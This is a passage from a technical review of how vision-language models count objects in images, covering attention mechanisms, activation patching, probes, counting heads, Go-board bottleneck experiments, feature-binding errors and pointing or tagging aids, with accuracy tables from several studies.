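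The flip alone requires one extra run, and the full formula requires three. The mirrored photograph needs a new pass through the encoder, but a swapped question can reuse the image tokens' states because the image comes before the question. Mirroring also makes printed words unreadable, and a vertical flip doesn't clearly turn "on" into "under".

Swapping the objects tests for a different error, where the model gives the same relation whichever object is the subject. If its scores are also the same, s(I, q) − s(I, q′) is zero. The check then shows that the answer is unreliable, but it can't identify the right one because the scores don't depend on which object is the subject.

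Flipped images can also be used in training. *SVQA-R1* (2025) rewards a model for changing its left–right answer when the photograph is mirrored, and its examples include boxes that should move to the other side. Unlike averaging at test time, this training could increase e itself, though a higher score on left–right questions wouldn't be enough to show that it had.

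## How a count is formed from image tokens

To count the cups in an image, a model has to find every cup and include each one exactly once, whereas it can name the relation between a cup and a plate after finding both only roughly. It must separate the cups from each other and from the background, select the cups rather than the plates, combine them into a total, and turn that total into a number word. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly divides counting into telling objects apart, representing a magnitude, and decoding it into a symbol.

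### Attention averages, so a total needs a trick

Forming the total is hard for a transformer because attention weights always add up to one. If a token attends only to four identical dots, each with the vector v, it receives 4 × ¼v = v. With five dots it receives 5 × ⅕v, which is also v. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that a transformer without position codes or a causal mask retains only the proportions of different items, so it represents the sequences 10 and 1100 identically.

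One solution is to attend to something else as well. Suppose a token gives the same attention score to each of n dots and to one fixed reference token. The reference token then gets the weight

1 / (n + 1),

which is 0.200 for four dots and 0.167 for five. An MLP can convert this weight back into n. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) describes small models that use the attention on a start token in this way, and *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) constructs a related mechanism that stores the total as 1/n and then inverts it. Neither mechanism numbers the individual items. The weights also get closer together as n grows (the step from nine dots to ten is only 0.009), so the same amount of noise does more harm to large counts.

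In a running count, the token over the third dot can represent "three so far" because each image token can attend to the ones before it. The model can then answer with the highest number reached.

### Estimating and enumerating

An estimate represents roughly how many objects there are, whereas enumeration registers each one individually. When people estimate, their typical error grows in proportion to the number of objects, which is called Weber's law. Enumeration goes wrong when it skips an object or counts one twice. The table compares an unbiased estimate, whose noise has a standard deviation of 5% of the true number, with an enumeration that has a 3.7% chance of missing each dot. The 3.7% was chosen to make both equally accurate at ten dots.

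| Dots | Estimate exactly right after rounding (%) | Enumeration exactly right (%) | Average number of dots missed in enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99 | 86 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 68 | 68 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 38 | 47 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 20 | 22 | 1.5 |

*Counting Circuits* compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B to people, who recognise up to about four items at a glance and estimate beyond that. In a two-dimensional plot of the model's states, images with one to four dots formed separate clusters, and those with more dots overlapped. A single noisy estimate for all numbers would produce the same pattern, so neither the clusters nor near-perfect answers up to four require a separate mechanism for small numbers.

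*NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models estimate number from the total area of the objects or from how far they spread, using images of 1 to 100 objects. If models relied on either cue, holding it constant should make the task harder. The best four of the seven models averaged 77.8% on ordinary images, 79.1% when the total area was fixed and 77.7% when the spread was fixed. This is good evidence against those two shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the models counted the objects one by one. They chose from 12 options, and the larger numbers were far apart (29, 46, 74 and 100, for instance), so a decent estimate would have been enough.

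Exact answers over a wide range are harder to explain by estimation. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many dots an image can contain before a model's exact accuracy falls below 80%. The limit was 6 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. An unbiased estimate would need noise of less than 0.3% to reach 80% exact accuracy at 150 dots, so Gemini probably uses a more exact method, perhaps in its hidden reasoning. The mechanistic evidence comes from small open models and may not apply to Gemini.

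If a model estimates the number of objects, its internal states should vary with the total and resemble each other more as the total grows. If it enumerates the objects with a running count, an object's state should also depend on how many objects came before it.

### From the image to the last prompt token

*Counting Circuits* tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on white images, 336 pixels square, with one to ten black dots. Each dot is centered in its own cell of 28 by 28 pixels, the area covered by one image token, so the model doesn't have to separate the dots from each other or pick them out from other objects. It counted the dots correctly in 76% of the images and was off by at most one in 96%.

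The researchers made 100 pairs of images with different numbers of dots, such as three and five, but otherwise the same layout. At each layer, they patched one group of tokens at a time and measured how often the answer changed to the number of dots in the other image.

Copying all the image tokens had a strong, steady effect before layer 15. After that the effect dropped sharply, while the effect of copying the last prompt token rose and peaked at layer 23. Copying the system prompt or the words of the question had almost no effect.

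The early result was almost guaranteed, because the image is the only difference between the two runs. Exchanging all its tokens before any later token has used them turns one run into the other. The experiment is more useful for showing when the count leaves the image tokens and what route it takes. Salazar and colleagues found that, for spatial relations, location reaches the answer mainly through the question's words. The count seems to go directly from the image to the last prompt token, as the information for recognising an object did in their experiments.

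The number starts to influence the model's answer at earlier layers than those where the logit lens can detect it. At the last token, the correct number word began to appear among the ten highest-scoring words between layers 19 and 26, and ranked first only at layers 27 and 28. The last token may first hold the quantity in a form that doesn't resemble a number word.

Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B showed the same transfer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image tokens also lost their influence, but the last prompt token didn't gain influence. *Counting Circuits* suggests that the necessary pathway is underdeveloped in this model, which counted only 24% of the dot images correctly. The result may also depend on whether LLaVA's first generated token is the number, since the model predicts only that token at the last prompt token's position.

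### Which attention heads carry the count

The researchers then patched one attention head at a time and measured how much each patch changed the difference between the two numbers' scores. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 43 of the 784 heads had an effect above the researchers' threshold of 0.05.

To interpret these heads, they developed HeadLens, which turns a single head's output into a list of words:

p_h = softmax(U · T(W_h z_h) + c).

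Here z_h is the head's output, W_h is its part of the layer's output matrix, and U and c belong to the model's own final step. T is a translator trained separately for each layer. The table lists six of the important heads with their patching scores and HeadLens results.

| Layer and head | Importance | Attention on the image (%) | Correct number in the top ten words (%) | Correct number in first place (%) |
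|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, head 1 | 0.39 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 18, head 10 | 0.52 | 94 | 13 | 3 |
| 19, head 23 | 0.15 | 54 | 30 | 14 |
| 22, head 13 | 0.29 | 54 | 68 | 48 |
| 26, head 25 | 0.72 | 31 | 92 | 77 |
| 26, head 26 | 0.80 | 3 | 83 | 55 |

*Counting Circuits* distinguishes two groups of counting heads. Routing heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attend to the image and carry count information to the text. Aggregation heads attend little to the image and use information that earlier layers have already delivered. The three most important heads, all in layer 26, are aggregation heads.

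The labels are partly guesswork. The main text says routing heads produce number words, but the appendix says they don't directly encode numbers. Heads such as head 10 in layer 18 clearly influence the answer, yet HeadLens rarely finds the right number in their output. These heads could carry a quantity in another form, or they could only signal that dots are present and later layers add up the signals.

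*Counting Circuits* also describes heads in layer 1 that attend to objects and whose outputs decode to words for colour and shape. Two late heads seem to signal whether objects are present and how difficult they are to count. The first yields "1" whenever any object is present. The second yields numbers mixed with other words, such as "unnecessary" for a single dot and Chinese words for "difficult" for larger counts. These descriptions rest on attention maps and decoded words, and no experiment shows that the model uses a signal of difficulty.

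The study also doesn't report how much counting accuracy falls when a group of heads is removed together. Its only ablation replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's average, to rank the heads for different tasks. Counting shared more than a third of its top 20 heads with reasoning-heavy tasks, but few with naming colours. The "counting circuit" is therefore a set of heads that individually affect the count, and it is unknown whether they could produce the count without the other heads. The researchers consider it infeasible to find a complete circuit because of the model's size and its backup heads.

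### Four dots and five

Suppose one picture has four dots, and another has the same four plus a fifth that comes last in reading order. The model could form the total in at least three ways. It could mark each dot as present and add up the marks only at the last prompt token. It could keep a running count at the dots and take the highest value. Or it could estimate the total and spread that estimate over tokens throughout the image, including the background. The table shows what the model should answer under each method when activations from the five-dot run are patched into the four-dot run.

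| State copied from the five-dot picture | Added up at the end | Running count | Estimate spread over the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All image tokens, early layer | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fifth dot, to the same place (empty before) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Fifth dot, over the fourth dot | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Fifth dot, over the first dot | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| All tokens without a dot in either picture | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Last prompt token, after the transfer | 5 | 5 | 5 |

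The 8 arises because the first dot now represents "five so far", and the next three dots raise the count to six, seven and eight. *Counting Circuits* tested the first and last rows, where all three accounts predict the same answer. Its patching shows where the count is at each stage, but not how the model forms it.

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested exchanges like those in the third and fourth rows, using pictures of one to nine shapes. In the first experiment, they replaced the last k objects of a target picture with the last k objects of a source picture. If the model takes the highest running count, it should answer

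max(N_source, N_target − k).

In the second, they replace the first k target objects with the last k source objects. If the count continues from there, it should reach N_source + N_target − k. The table shows the average probabilities (in per cent) of this predicted answer and of the answer before the exchange, when the question comes after the image.

| Exchange | k | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, predicted | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, earlier answer | InternVL3.5, predicted | InternVL3.5, earlier answer |
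|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the last objects | 1 | 64 | 25 | 57 | 25 |
| Over the last objects | 2 | 77 | 2 | 73 | 10 |
| Over the first objects | 1 | 24 | 56 | 36 | 54 |
| Over the first objects | 2 | 49 | 38 | 56 | 16 |
| Over the first objects | 3 | 54 | 27 | 53 | 11 |

These results are the best causal evidence for a running count. Swapping one object for another leaves the number of objects unchanged, so a model that only added up marks should give the same answer. When the source picture in the first experiment had fewer objects, the answer instead tended to fall to N_target − k, as expected if the highest remaining count belongs to the last original object. Damaging an object so that the model no longer recognises it would also lower the answer, but couldn't raise it to the source's larger number.

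The second experiment is less convincing. When one object was exchanged, both models usually kept their earlier answer, and even when three were exchanged, the predicted answer had a probability of only just over 50%. The models may compute each later object's place partly from all earlier objects, not just the one immediately before it. The image encoder may also put some information about each object's place into its vector before the language model starts, in which case changing the first object wouldn't fully update the others.

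### Where the running count sits, and when

Hasani and colleagues built CountScope to read the count at a single object. They copy the object's internal state into a simple second picture, ask the model how many objects that picture contains, and record its answer. In pictures of five identical shapes, the model most often answered with the object's own place in the sequence for the first three objects and the fifth, with probabilities from 51% to 76%. For the fourth, it answered "5" more often than "4". In real photographs, the correct place had an average probability of 38%, against 15% for other numbers, and answers for the fourth and fifth objects tended to be too low.

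CountScope changes the model's answer in the second picture, which shows that the later layers can use the copied state as a number, but not that the model used that number in the original picture. The fifth object in reading order is also likely to be near the bottom, so its state could produce a high number because of its position rather than the number of objects before it. Keeping an object in a fixed place while varying how many come before it would separate these two explanations.

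Copying background tokens also produced the total count. In images of 10 by 10 patches, background tokens gave the correct count with a probability of 61%, compared with 42% for tokens over objects. But these images contained at most five objects, so the researchers copied far more background tokens than object tokens. In images of 3 by 3 patches, where the two groups were closer in size, object tokens did slightly better (48% against 44%). Copying equal numbers of tokens would show whether the background is more informative.

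The count also takes several layers to develop. When Hasani and colleagues copied states only up to a chosen layer and let the model compute the remaining layers, small counts became readable from about layer 5, but a count of nine only by about layer 16. This fits well with *Counting Circuits*, where the last prompt token starts to take over from the image tokens at layer 15. The model may finish most of the count within the image tokens and then transfer the result.

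Hasani and colleagues find that larger counts appear in later layers and conclude that they require this depth, which would limit how far a model can count. Larger counts would need more layers if each object's count had to be computed from the previous object's count. But a token can attend to all earlier objects at once, and the constructions with weights such as 1/(n + 1) need no chain of steps. Large numbers may instead appear late because of how the trained models happen to work, or because large counts differ only slightly in early layers.

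The two studies' results differ for later layers. Hasani and colleagues calculated the average difference between the states of objects at two places in the sequence and added it to an object's state in layers 21 to 26. Shifts of one or two places moved the answer towards the intended number fairly well, but larger shifts worked less well. In *Counting Circuits*, replacing the same model's image tokens had lost most of its effect by those layers. The studies used different pictures and measures, and nobody has run both interventions on the same examples.

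Both findings are also less well supported than the patching scores suggest. In Hasani and colleagues' accuracy tests, when the question came last, Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted correctly in only 31% to 42% of the pictures with identical shapes. Judging by the percentages, there were only 36 such pictures, but a mechanism for a running count evidently doesn't guarantee a correct total.

### The steps with weaker evidence

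For separating the items, *Counting Circuits* trained a probe to judge whether two image tokens belong to the same object. It scores the pair as

(W x_i) · (W x_j),

where W is a learned matrix. The probe improved gradually through the early and middle layers and got worse in the late ones. This shows that the tokens contain information about object boundaries, but the researchers didn't alter that information to see whether the count changed.

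A second probe predicted the count from the average of the tokens covering the objects. Averaging the tokens of identical dots removes information about how many there are, so this probe did poorly in early layers, as expected. Its accuracy rose steeply between layers 15 and 23, so by then individual tokens must have contained some information about the total or about their place in the sequence. *Counting Circuits* takes this as confirmation of its patching results. But the image tokens lose their influence on the answer in these same layers, so some of the information the probe found may have appeared too late to affect the answer.

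The evidence on selecting the right kind of object also comes mainly from decoding. When the image comes before the question, the model processes the image without information about whether it will have to count cups or plates. It could handle this by keeping a separate count for each kind. When objects of one kind were grouped together, CountScope usually returned the count for that kind rather than the total. In text lists, the count often restarted when the same kind reappeared after a long interruption. A direct test of this step in images would be to patch a cup's count and check whether only the answer about cups changes.

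*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) gives some causal evidence about the last step, producing the number word. The researchers trained probes on the last prompt token and used them to steer InternVL2-1B away from its wrong number and towards the right one. On images with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%, while steering along random directions didn't help. The probe directions therefore influence which number the model writes. Since the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction, the gain doesn't show that the model already had the right count and failed to use it. Steering towards an arbitrary wrong number would test how general the control is.

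### Training the counting heads

*Counting Circuits* also tried to improve counting by training on 8,000 simple images of dots and polygons. The researchers fine-tuned the attention layers with a small set of added weights, using a reward that increased when selected layers attended to the objects. They also rescaled the attention scores of the counting heads. The table shows accuracy on three sets of more realistic images before and after these changes.

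| Model | Generated photorealistic images (%) | PixMo-Count photographs (%) | CountBenchQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.5 → 84.8 | 58.8 → 64.2 | 80.4 → 82.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.8 → 91.2 | 58.8 → 67.0 | 88.0 → 90.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.3 → 60.1 | 31.9 → 32.6 | 42.2 → 47.9 |

Training on one to ten dots also improved Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on larger numbers, from 35% to 48% on 11 to 20 dots and from 10% to 18% on 21 to 30.

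A little over half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gain on the first two sets came from ordinary fine-tuning, without the parts that target particular layers or heads. Rewarding attention to objects added 2.6 and 1.7 points on the two sets, respectively, and rescaling the heads added another 2.5 and 0.8. The generated set has only 180 images, so 2.5 points amounts to four or five answers.

The rescaling is also unclear. According to the paper, it sharpens a head's attention by multiplying its attention scores by 1.2 times the head's importance. But the top 20 heads have importance scores from 0.05 to 0.80, so the factor would be below one for all of them and would flatten their attention. The researchers presumably normalised the importance scores first, but they don't describe this.

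Qwen2.5-VL-7B also gained an average of 1.5 points on three general visual benchmarks. Similar training on naming colours and shapes lowered the average by 0.3 points, which suggests that training on counting helps in a way that training on simple recognition doesn't. These results are weaker evidence for the proposed roles of the heads, because the study reports no comparison with rescaling the same number of randomly chosen heads.

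## Where counting breaks down, and what repairs it

Counting can fail at any step, from separating the objects to writing the number word. One way to find the failing step is to compare the actual number of objects, the number that can be read from the model's internal states, and the number the model reports.

### Three counts of one board

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* makes this comparison with pictures of Go boards. Each of the board's 361 points matches one patch and may hold a black stone, a white stone or nothing, and the model has to count the black stones. The researchers built a small vision-language model, with two layers in the encoder and two in the language model, so they controlled which numbers it saw in training. It learned to count letters in text up to 99 but stones in pictures only up to 49.

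To find the hidden count, they trained a probe on the encoder's output to judge whether a patch shows a black stone, then added up its answers:

N_hidden = Σ_i probe(z_i),

where z_i is the vector of patch i and each answer is 0 or 1. If a board has 60 black stones, the probe finds all 60 and the model writes 49, the vision gap |N_true − N_hidden| is 0 and the language gap |N_hidden − N_stated| is 11.

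| Number of items | Letters counted correctly | Stones counted correctly | Vision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 50–99 | 100% | about 0% | about 0 |
| 100–120 | accuracy collapses | about 0% | about 0 |

The probe was trained only on boards with up to 49 stones but still found them on fuller boards, so the encoder can tell the stones apart even there. The researchers place the failure at the last step, which they call symbolic mapping, where the model should turn a quantity into a number word.

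However, the probe detects stones one at a time and the researchers add them up, so it doesn't show that the encoder contains a total. Since every stone fills its own patch, a similar probe on the raw pixels would probably find them too. The model could have failed at the addition, before choosing a number word.

A comparison task gives more direct evidence of a total. The model judged whether a board had as many black stones as a string had of a certain letter. With 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although it could never state the number. The model therefore has some information about the quantity, but a rough estimate may be enough to reject many of the mismatched pairs. The paper's introduction gives 110 stones as an example of a successful comparison, but its results show accuracy at chance above 99.

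The wrong answers were often 49, 5, 6 or an empty reply. The researchers take this as a sign that the model falls back on memorised numbers. But the model writes numbers digit by digit, so "5" for a board with 57 stones could also be a correct first digit followed by an early stop.

They also report that counting stones and counting letters relied on entirely different attention heads in 74% of cases, and see this as evidence that the model has no shared representation of number. But this language model has only four heads, so if each task depended on one head picked at random, the heads would differ 75% of the time. The result means little unless we know how many heads each task needed.

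### Hiding stones

The masking test checks whether the model uses the stones that the probe finds. It blocks attention to the tokens of k black stones, which should lower the answer by exactly k. The answer fell by k in nearly every case when k was between one and three. Accuracy began to drop at four, and at five the answer was right in 77% of cases according to the text, or 73% according to a figure caption.

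This is good causal evidence that each stone's token adds one to the count. It would be stronger with a control in which hiding white stones or empty places leaves the answer unchanged. The test also covers only boards with up to 49 stones, where the model already counts perfectly, so it can't show which step fails on fuller boards.

The researchers repeated the main comparison with Qwen3-VL-32B on 6 by 6 boards with up to 20 black stones. Its accuracy fell quickly above five stones and approached zero by 15, even with step-by-step reasoning. But the hidden count was off by less than 0.1 on average, and probes found the stones with over 99% accuracy through the first 40 layers of the language model and only slightly less accurately after that. In this model too, the encoder registers the stones and a later step goes wrong. However, the study didn't control Qwen's training pictures, so the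 drop above five stones may have nothing to do with the range of counts it was trained on. Stones that each fill exactly one image token are also easy for the encoder, and the researchers acknowledge that overlapping or hidden objects could cause perception errors.

*CountVideoBench* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that caption matching gives an encoder almost no training in representing number, and that the language model inherits this weakness. It partly relies on earlier work in which CLIP failed to match pictures with captions that stated the number of objects. As with left and right, that failure concerns only the pooled vector and the caption score. The patch vectors, which the language model receives, may still mark the individual objects.

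### A total that can be read from one vector

El-Shangiti and colleagues looked for the total only in the last token of the prompt, so their probes couldn't rely on adding up objects afterwards. They tested two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models on pictures of one to nine objects. They trained one probe to predict the true count, another the model's answer, and a third whether that answer was wrong.

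The probes for the true count were nearly perfect for Qwen3-VL-8B, but the model answered only 67% correctly on pictures of objects that shared a colour but differed in shape. The right number must therefore have been readable from the model's activations for many of the pictures it got wrong. This is better evidence of a late failure than the stone probe, though only for small numbers and for pictures like those used to train the Qwen probes.

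The true count also became readable in earlier layers than the model's answer did, and the probes for the true count used different directions in the vector from the probes for the answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model stores the right count along one direction and produces its answer from another. But nonlinear probes can end up with different weights just because their random starting weights differed. Comparing two probes trained on the same labels would show how much of the difference this explains.

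The error detectors' scores make them look like stronger evidence than they are. In InternVL2-1B, they reached an F1 score above 90%. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged answers that are wrong. This model is wrong so often that flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 83% to 87%. A detector can also do well without any information about the correct count, by picking up on whether a picture contains many objects, since models make more mistakes on those pictures.

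### Readable states and states that matter

A model may not use a total to produce its answer, even when a probe can decode that total perfectly from its activations. Huang and Chang (2025) show this most clearly in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count one to ten black squares and rectangles. The model has no language component and predicts the count from a class token.

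In the basic test, one picture shows objects A and B and the other shows only A. The researchers copied states at each layer from the model's run on one picture to its run on the other, and separately trained linear probes to read the count.

| State | Layers | Probe accuracy | Does copying the state change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of an object | Early | Low | Yes, if the copy adds or removes object B |
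| Patch of an object | Middle | Rising, but well below 90% | Yes, even for object A, which is in both pictures |
| Patch of an object | Final | Above 90% | No |
| Class token | Middle | Above 90% | No |
| Class token | Final | Above 90% | Yes |

In the middle layers, copying A's patch from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though A was already in the same place in the one-object picture. The patch must have contained something about the rest of the two-object picture. It didn't contain a reliable total, because when Huang and Chang copied the one shared object from a picture of four, the answer rose from 1 to 2 and never to 4.

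The tests themselves partly explain the mismatch in the middle layers. The probe had to choose among ten numbers, whereas the copied state only had to change the answer from 1 to 2, which a vague signal for "more" could do. In the final layers, the patches can't affect the answer, whatever they contain, because no later step uses them once the class token has collected information from them. In the middle layers, the class token already holds a readable count, but later layers keep adding information from the patches, which overrides a copied state.

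The researchers checked the pattern on 20 pairs of pictures in one model. That is enough to show that, in counting, a probe can read information that the model doesn't use, but not how often this happens in a vision-language model. So 99% probe accuracy on the Go boards deep in Qwen's language model doesn't prove that those layers still use the stones' tokens.

### Interference between similar objects

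A different explanation starts from how models represent several objects at once. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, attribute many errors to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping each object's features together. Suppose a model represented a picture only by adding up feature vectors. A red square and a blue circle would give

v_red + v_square + v_blue + v_circle,

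which is also the sum for a blue square and a red circle. Real models keep separate vectors for separate patches, but features could still get mixed when attention gathers information from several objects at once. People avoid such mix-ups by attending to one object at a time.

Several tests support the account's prediction that models make more errors when objects share features. GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found a green circle among red ones, even with 50 distractors. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steeply as more were added. Models also described scenes less accurately when the scenes contained more triplets of objects with overlapping features. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could lead a model to wrongly report a yellow X.

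In the counting test, the same models were accurate up to about five objects and much less accurate with six or more. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues compare the limit with the four to six items that people can judge at a glance. That range comes from earlier psychological studies, not from people tested on the same pictures. The comparison is also loose because the models had to describe each picture before giving a number, which is closer to going through the objects than to a quick glance.

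Results from newer models don't confirm the effect of similarity on counting. El-Shangiti and colleagues varied the same two features across four sets of pictures, and the table shows the models' ordinary accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | Identical objects | Different colours | Different shapes | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 24 | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| InternVL2-4B | 40 | 40 | 43 | 35 |
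| Qwen3-VL-2B | 70 | 72 | 61 | 72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91 | 92 | 67 | 79 |

If the binding account is right, the last column should be the highest and the first the lowest. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 11 points higher on identical objects than on fully varied ones. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) likewise reports particular trouble with pictures that mix several types of object. This may be because a single description fits every identical object, while a mixed set requires the model to recognise several kinds.

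The interference account also fits identical objects poorly in principle, because ten black dots have no differing colours or shapes to mix up. A model can still confuse the dots with each other, but then it is failing to separate objects rather than failing to attach features to them. The evidence for interference is much stronger for tasks that require naming or finding features. Assouel and colleagues trace binding errors to failures in the spatial indices that models use to keep objects apart.

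*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell et al., 2026) provides mechanistic evidence from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model's vectors for two objects were more alike if the objects shared a colour or a shape. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected if objects share feature codes, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if each combination of features has its own code. When the model searched for a target, it attended more to distractors that shared a feature with the target. These results show that the conditions for interference exist, but not that the misplaced attention caused the errors.

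The limit near five isn't general either, since Jia and colleagues found that two Gemini models could count up to 150 dots exactly. Hidden reasoning may explain part of this, as the binding account would predict. Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and 3,146 for pictures of 150 dots. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5 mini counted reliably only up to two dots instead of seven, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only up to four instead of seven.

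### Training to count, with and without pointing

Ordinary training on counts can produce a model that works only for the numbers it has seen. Haputhanthri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 pictures of six to ten coloured shapes and tested it on pictures of 11 to 15. One version learned to give the number directly, while the other learned to write the coordinates, shape and colour of every object first. On the larger numbers, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%, but the version that listed the objects still counted well.

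The direct version's collapse resembles the Go-board model's collapse beyond 49 stones. Not all training leads to this. In *Counting Circuits*, training on one to ten dots also helped with larger numbers.

Pointing probably helps by making the model attend to one object at a time and by leaving a written list from which it can take the total. In the training examples, each pair of coordinates has a running number, so the last label gives the count. The model no longer has to turn a visual quantity into a number it never used to describe a picture. Writing a row of dots before the answer worked less well than writing coordinates, so extra tokens alone don't explain the gain.

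Haputhanthri and colleagues also examined Molmo-7B, an open model that already points when it counts. They swapped its attention maps while it was writing coordinates. When they replaced the current map with one for a later object, the model pointed to that object and continued from there, skipping those in between. When they replaced a late map with an earlier one, the model pointed to the earlier object again but then resumed from where it had been. The model therefore keeps some record of its progress. Most of this effect came from heads in layer 19.

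The researchers also trained both versions on about 21,700 photographs of one to ten people or objects and again tested them on 11 to 15. The pointing version generalized better to the larger numbers, but both versions had difficulty even with one to ten.

### Marks without training

Asking an untrained model to point is much less reliable. Jia and colleagues let models place numbered tags on a picture and look at the result before answering. The table shows exact accuracy in per cent without and with the tags. Pointing error is the typical distance between a tag and its object, in thousandths of the picture's shorter side.

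| Model | Dots, up to 60 | Photographs, 8–80 objects | Photographs, 2–10 objects | Pointing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 → 94 | 52 → 45 | 89 → 87 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36 → 50 | 23 → 22 | 71 → 71 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48 → 36 | 25 → 32 | 66 → 79 | 8.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 → 28 | 14 → 12 | 59 → 68 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72 → 62 | 24 → 21 | 74 → 82 | 33.9 |
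| GPT-5 mini | 48 → 18 | 12 → 12 | 67 → 66 | 40.4 |

Only Flash-Lite's gain on dots and Qwen's gain on photographs with few objects are clearly larger than chance. Tags gave no reliable improvement on dense photographs in any of the nine models tested. Listing coordinates without seeing them drawn, a method from *Getting to the Point* (2026), did at least as well as tags in 11 of 15 comparisons.

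The tags do show which step fails. When the researchers secretly removed a correct tag, Gemini 3.7 Flash put it back 84% of the time, and its final answer matched the number of visible tags equally often. A model that points precisely thus takes its answer from the tags, so tagging handles the total and the number word. The model must still find every object. In dense photographs, Flash-Lite missed 38 of every 100 objects but tagged only about four twice. This limits the conclusion from the Go boards, where every stone was easy to detect, because many errors in crowded photographs come from missed objects.

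### Lines, enlargements and second attempts

Lines drawn across the picture are meant to divide one large count into several small ones. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) added three horizontal lines and told the model to scan the picture row by row. The numbers below are per cent accuracy on drawn and rendered scenes of 10 to 20 objects.

| Model | Flat drawings | Rendered 3D scenes | Photographs |
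|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 → 39 | 15 → 31 | 30 → 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 → 11 | 17 → 22 | 2 → 6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 → 19 | 14 → 36 | 29 → 32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 → 41 | 9 → 27 | 19 → 17 |

The gains mostly disappear on photographs, and Qwen's large gain on drawings looks suspicious. With the lines, Qwen gave the right number for 45%, 59% and 77% of the drawings with 12, 16 and 20 objects, but for only 13% and 10% of those with 14 and 18. The three lines divide each drawing into four rows, and 12, 16 and 20 are multiples of four. Qwen may have estimated the number of objects in one row and multiplied by four, which would raise its accuracy on those numbers without improving its ability to count. However, this doesn't explain why it was right for 41% of the drawings with ten objects, and the 3D scenes show no such pattern.

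In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a coordinate grid was the most useful addition to the tags. It raised Flash-Lite's accuracy from 40% to 46% on a mixture of dots and dense photographs, probably because it helped the model place its tags.

Higher resolution should help if small objects share an image token, but there is little evidence for this. Jia and colleagues came closest to testing it when they added a zoom tool to the tags. Flash-Lite's accuracy on dots rose from 50% to 58%, or four more pictures out of 50, but zooming had little effect on the larger mixed set. Cutting the picture into four overlapping tiles and counting the objects in each gave an accuracy of only 3% on dense photographs, because the model counted objects at the borders twice and reported objects in empty tiles.

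El-Shangiti and colleagues tried to repair the last step with a second prompt. Whenever their error detector flagged an answer, they showed it to the model and asked it to reconsider. This raised InternVL2-4B's accuracy from 35% to 50% on objects with different colours and shapes, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 80% to 89% on photographs from CountBench. Asking the models to reconsider every answer worked just as well in these two cases, so the detector mainly saved computation. With InternVL2-1B, however, reconsidering every answer lowered accuracy on the varied objects from 27% to 24%, while reconsidering only flagged answers raised it to 32%. None of these pictures contained more than nine objects.

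Asking a model to check its count can also make the count worse. In Jia and colleagues' tagging experiment, Flash-Lite scored 40% when the prompt asked whether it had missed anything and 46% when it didn't. With that question in the prompt, the model more often gave a total higher than the number of tags it had placed, without adding any tags, and those answers were right only 17% of the time.
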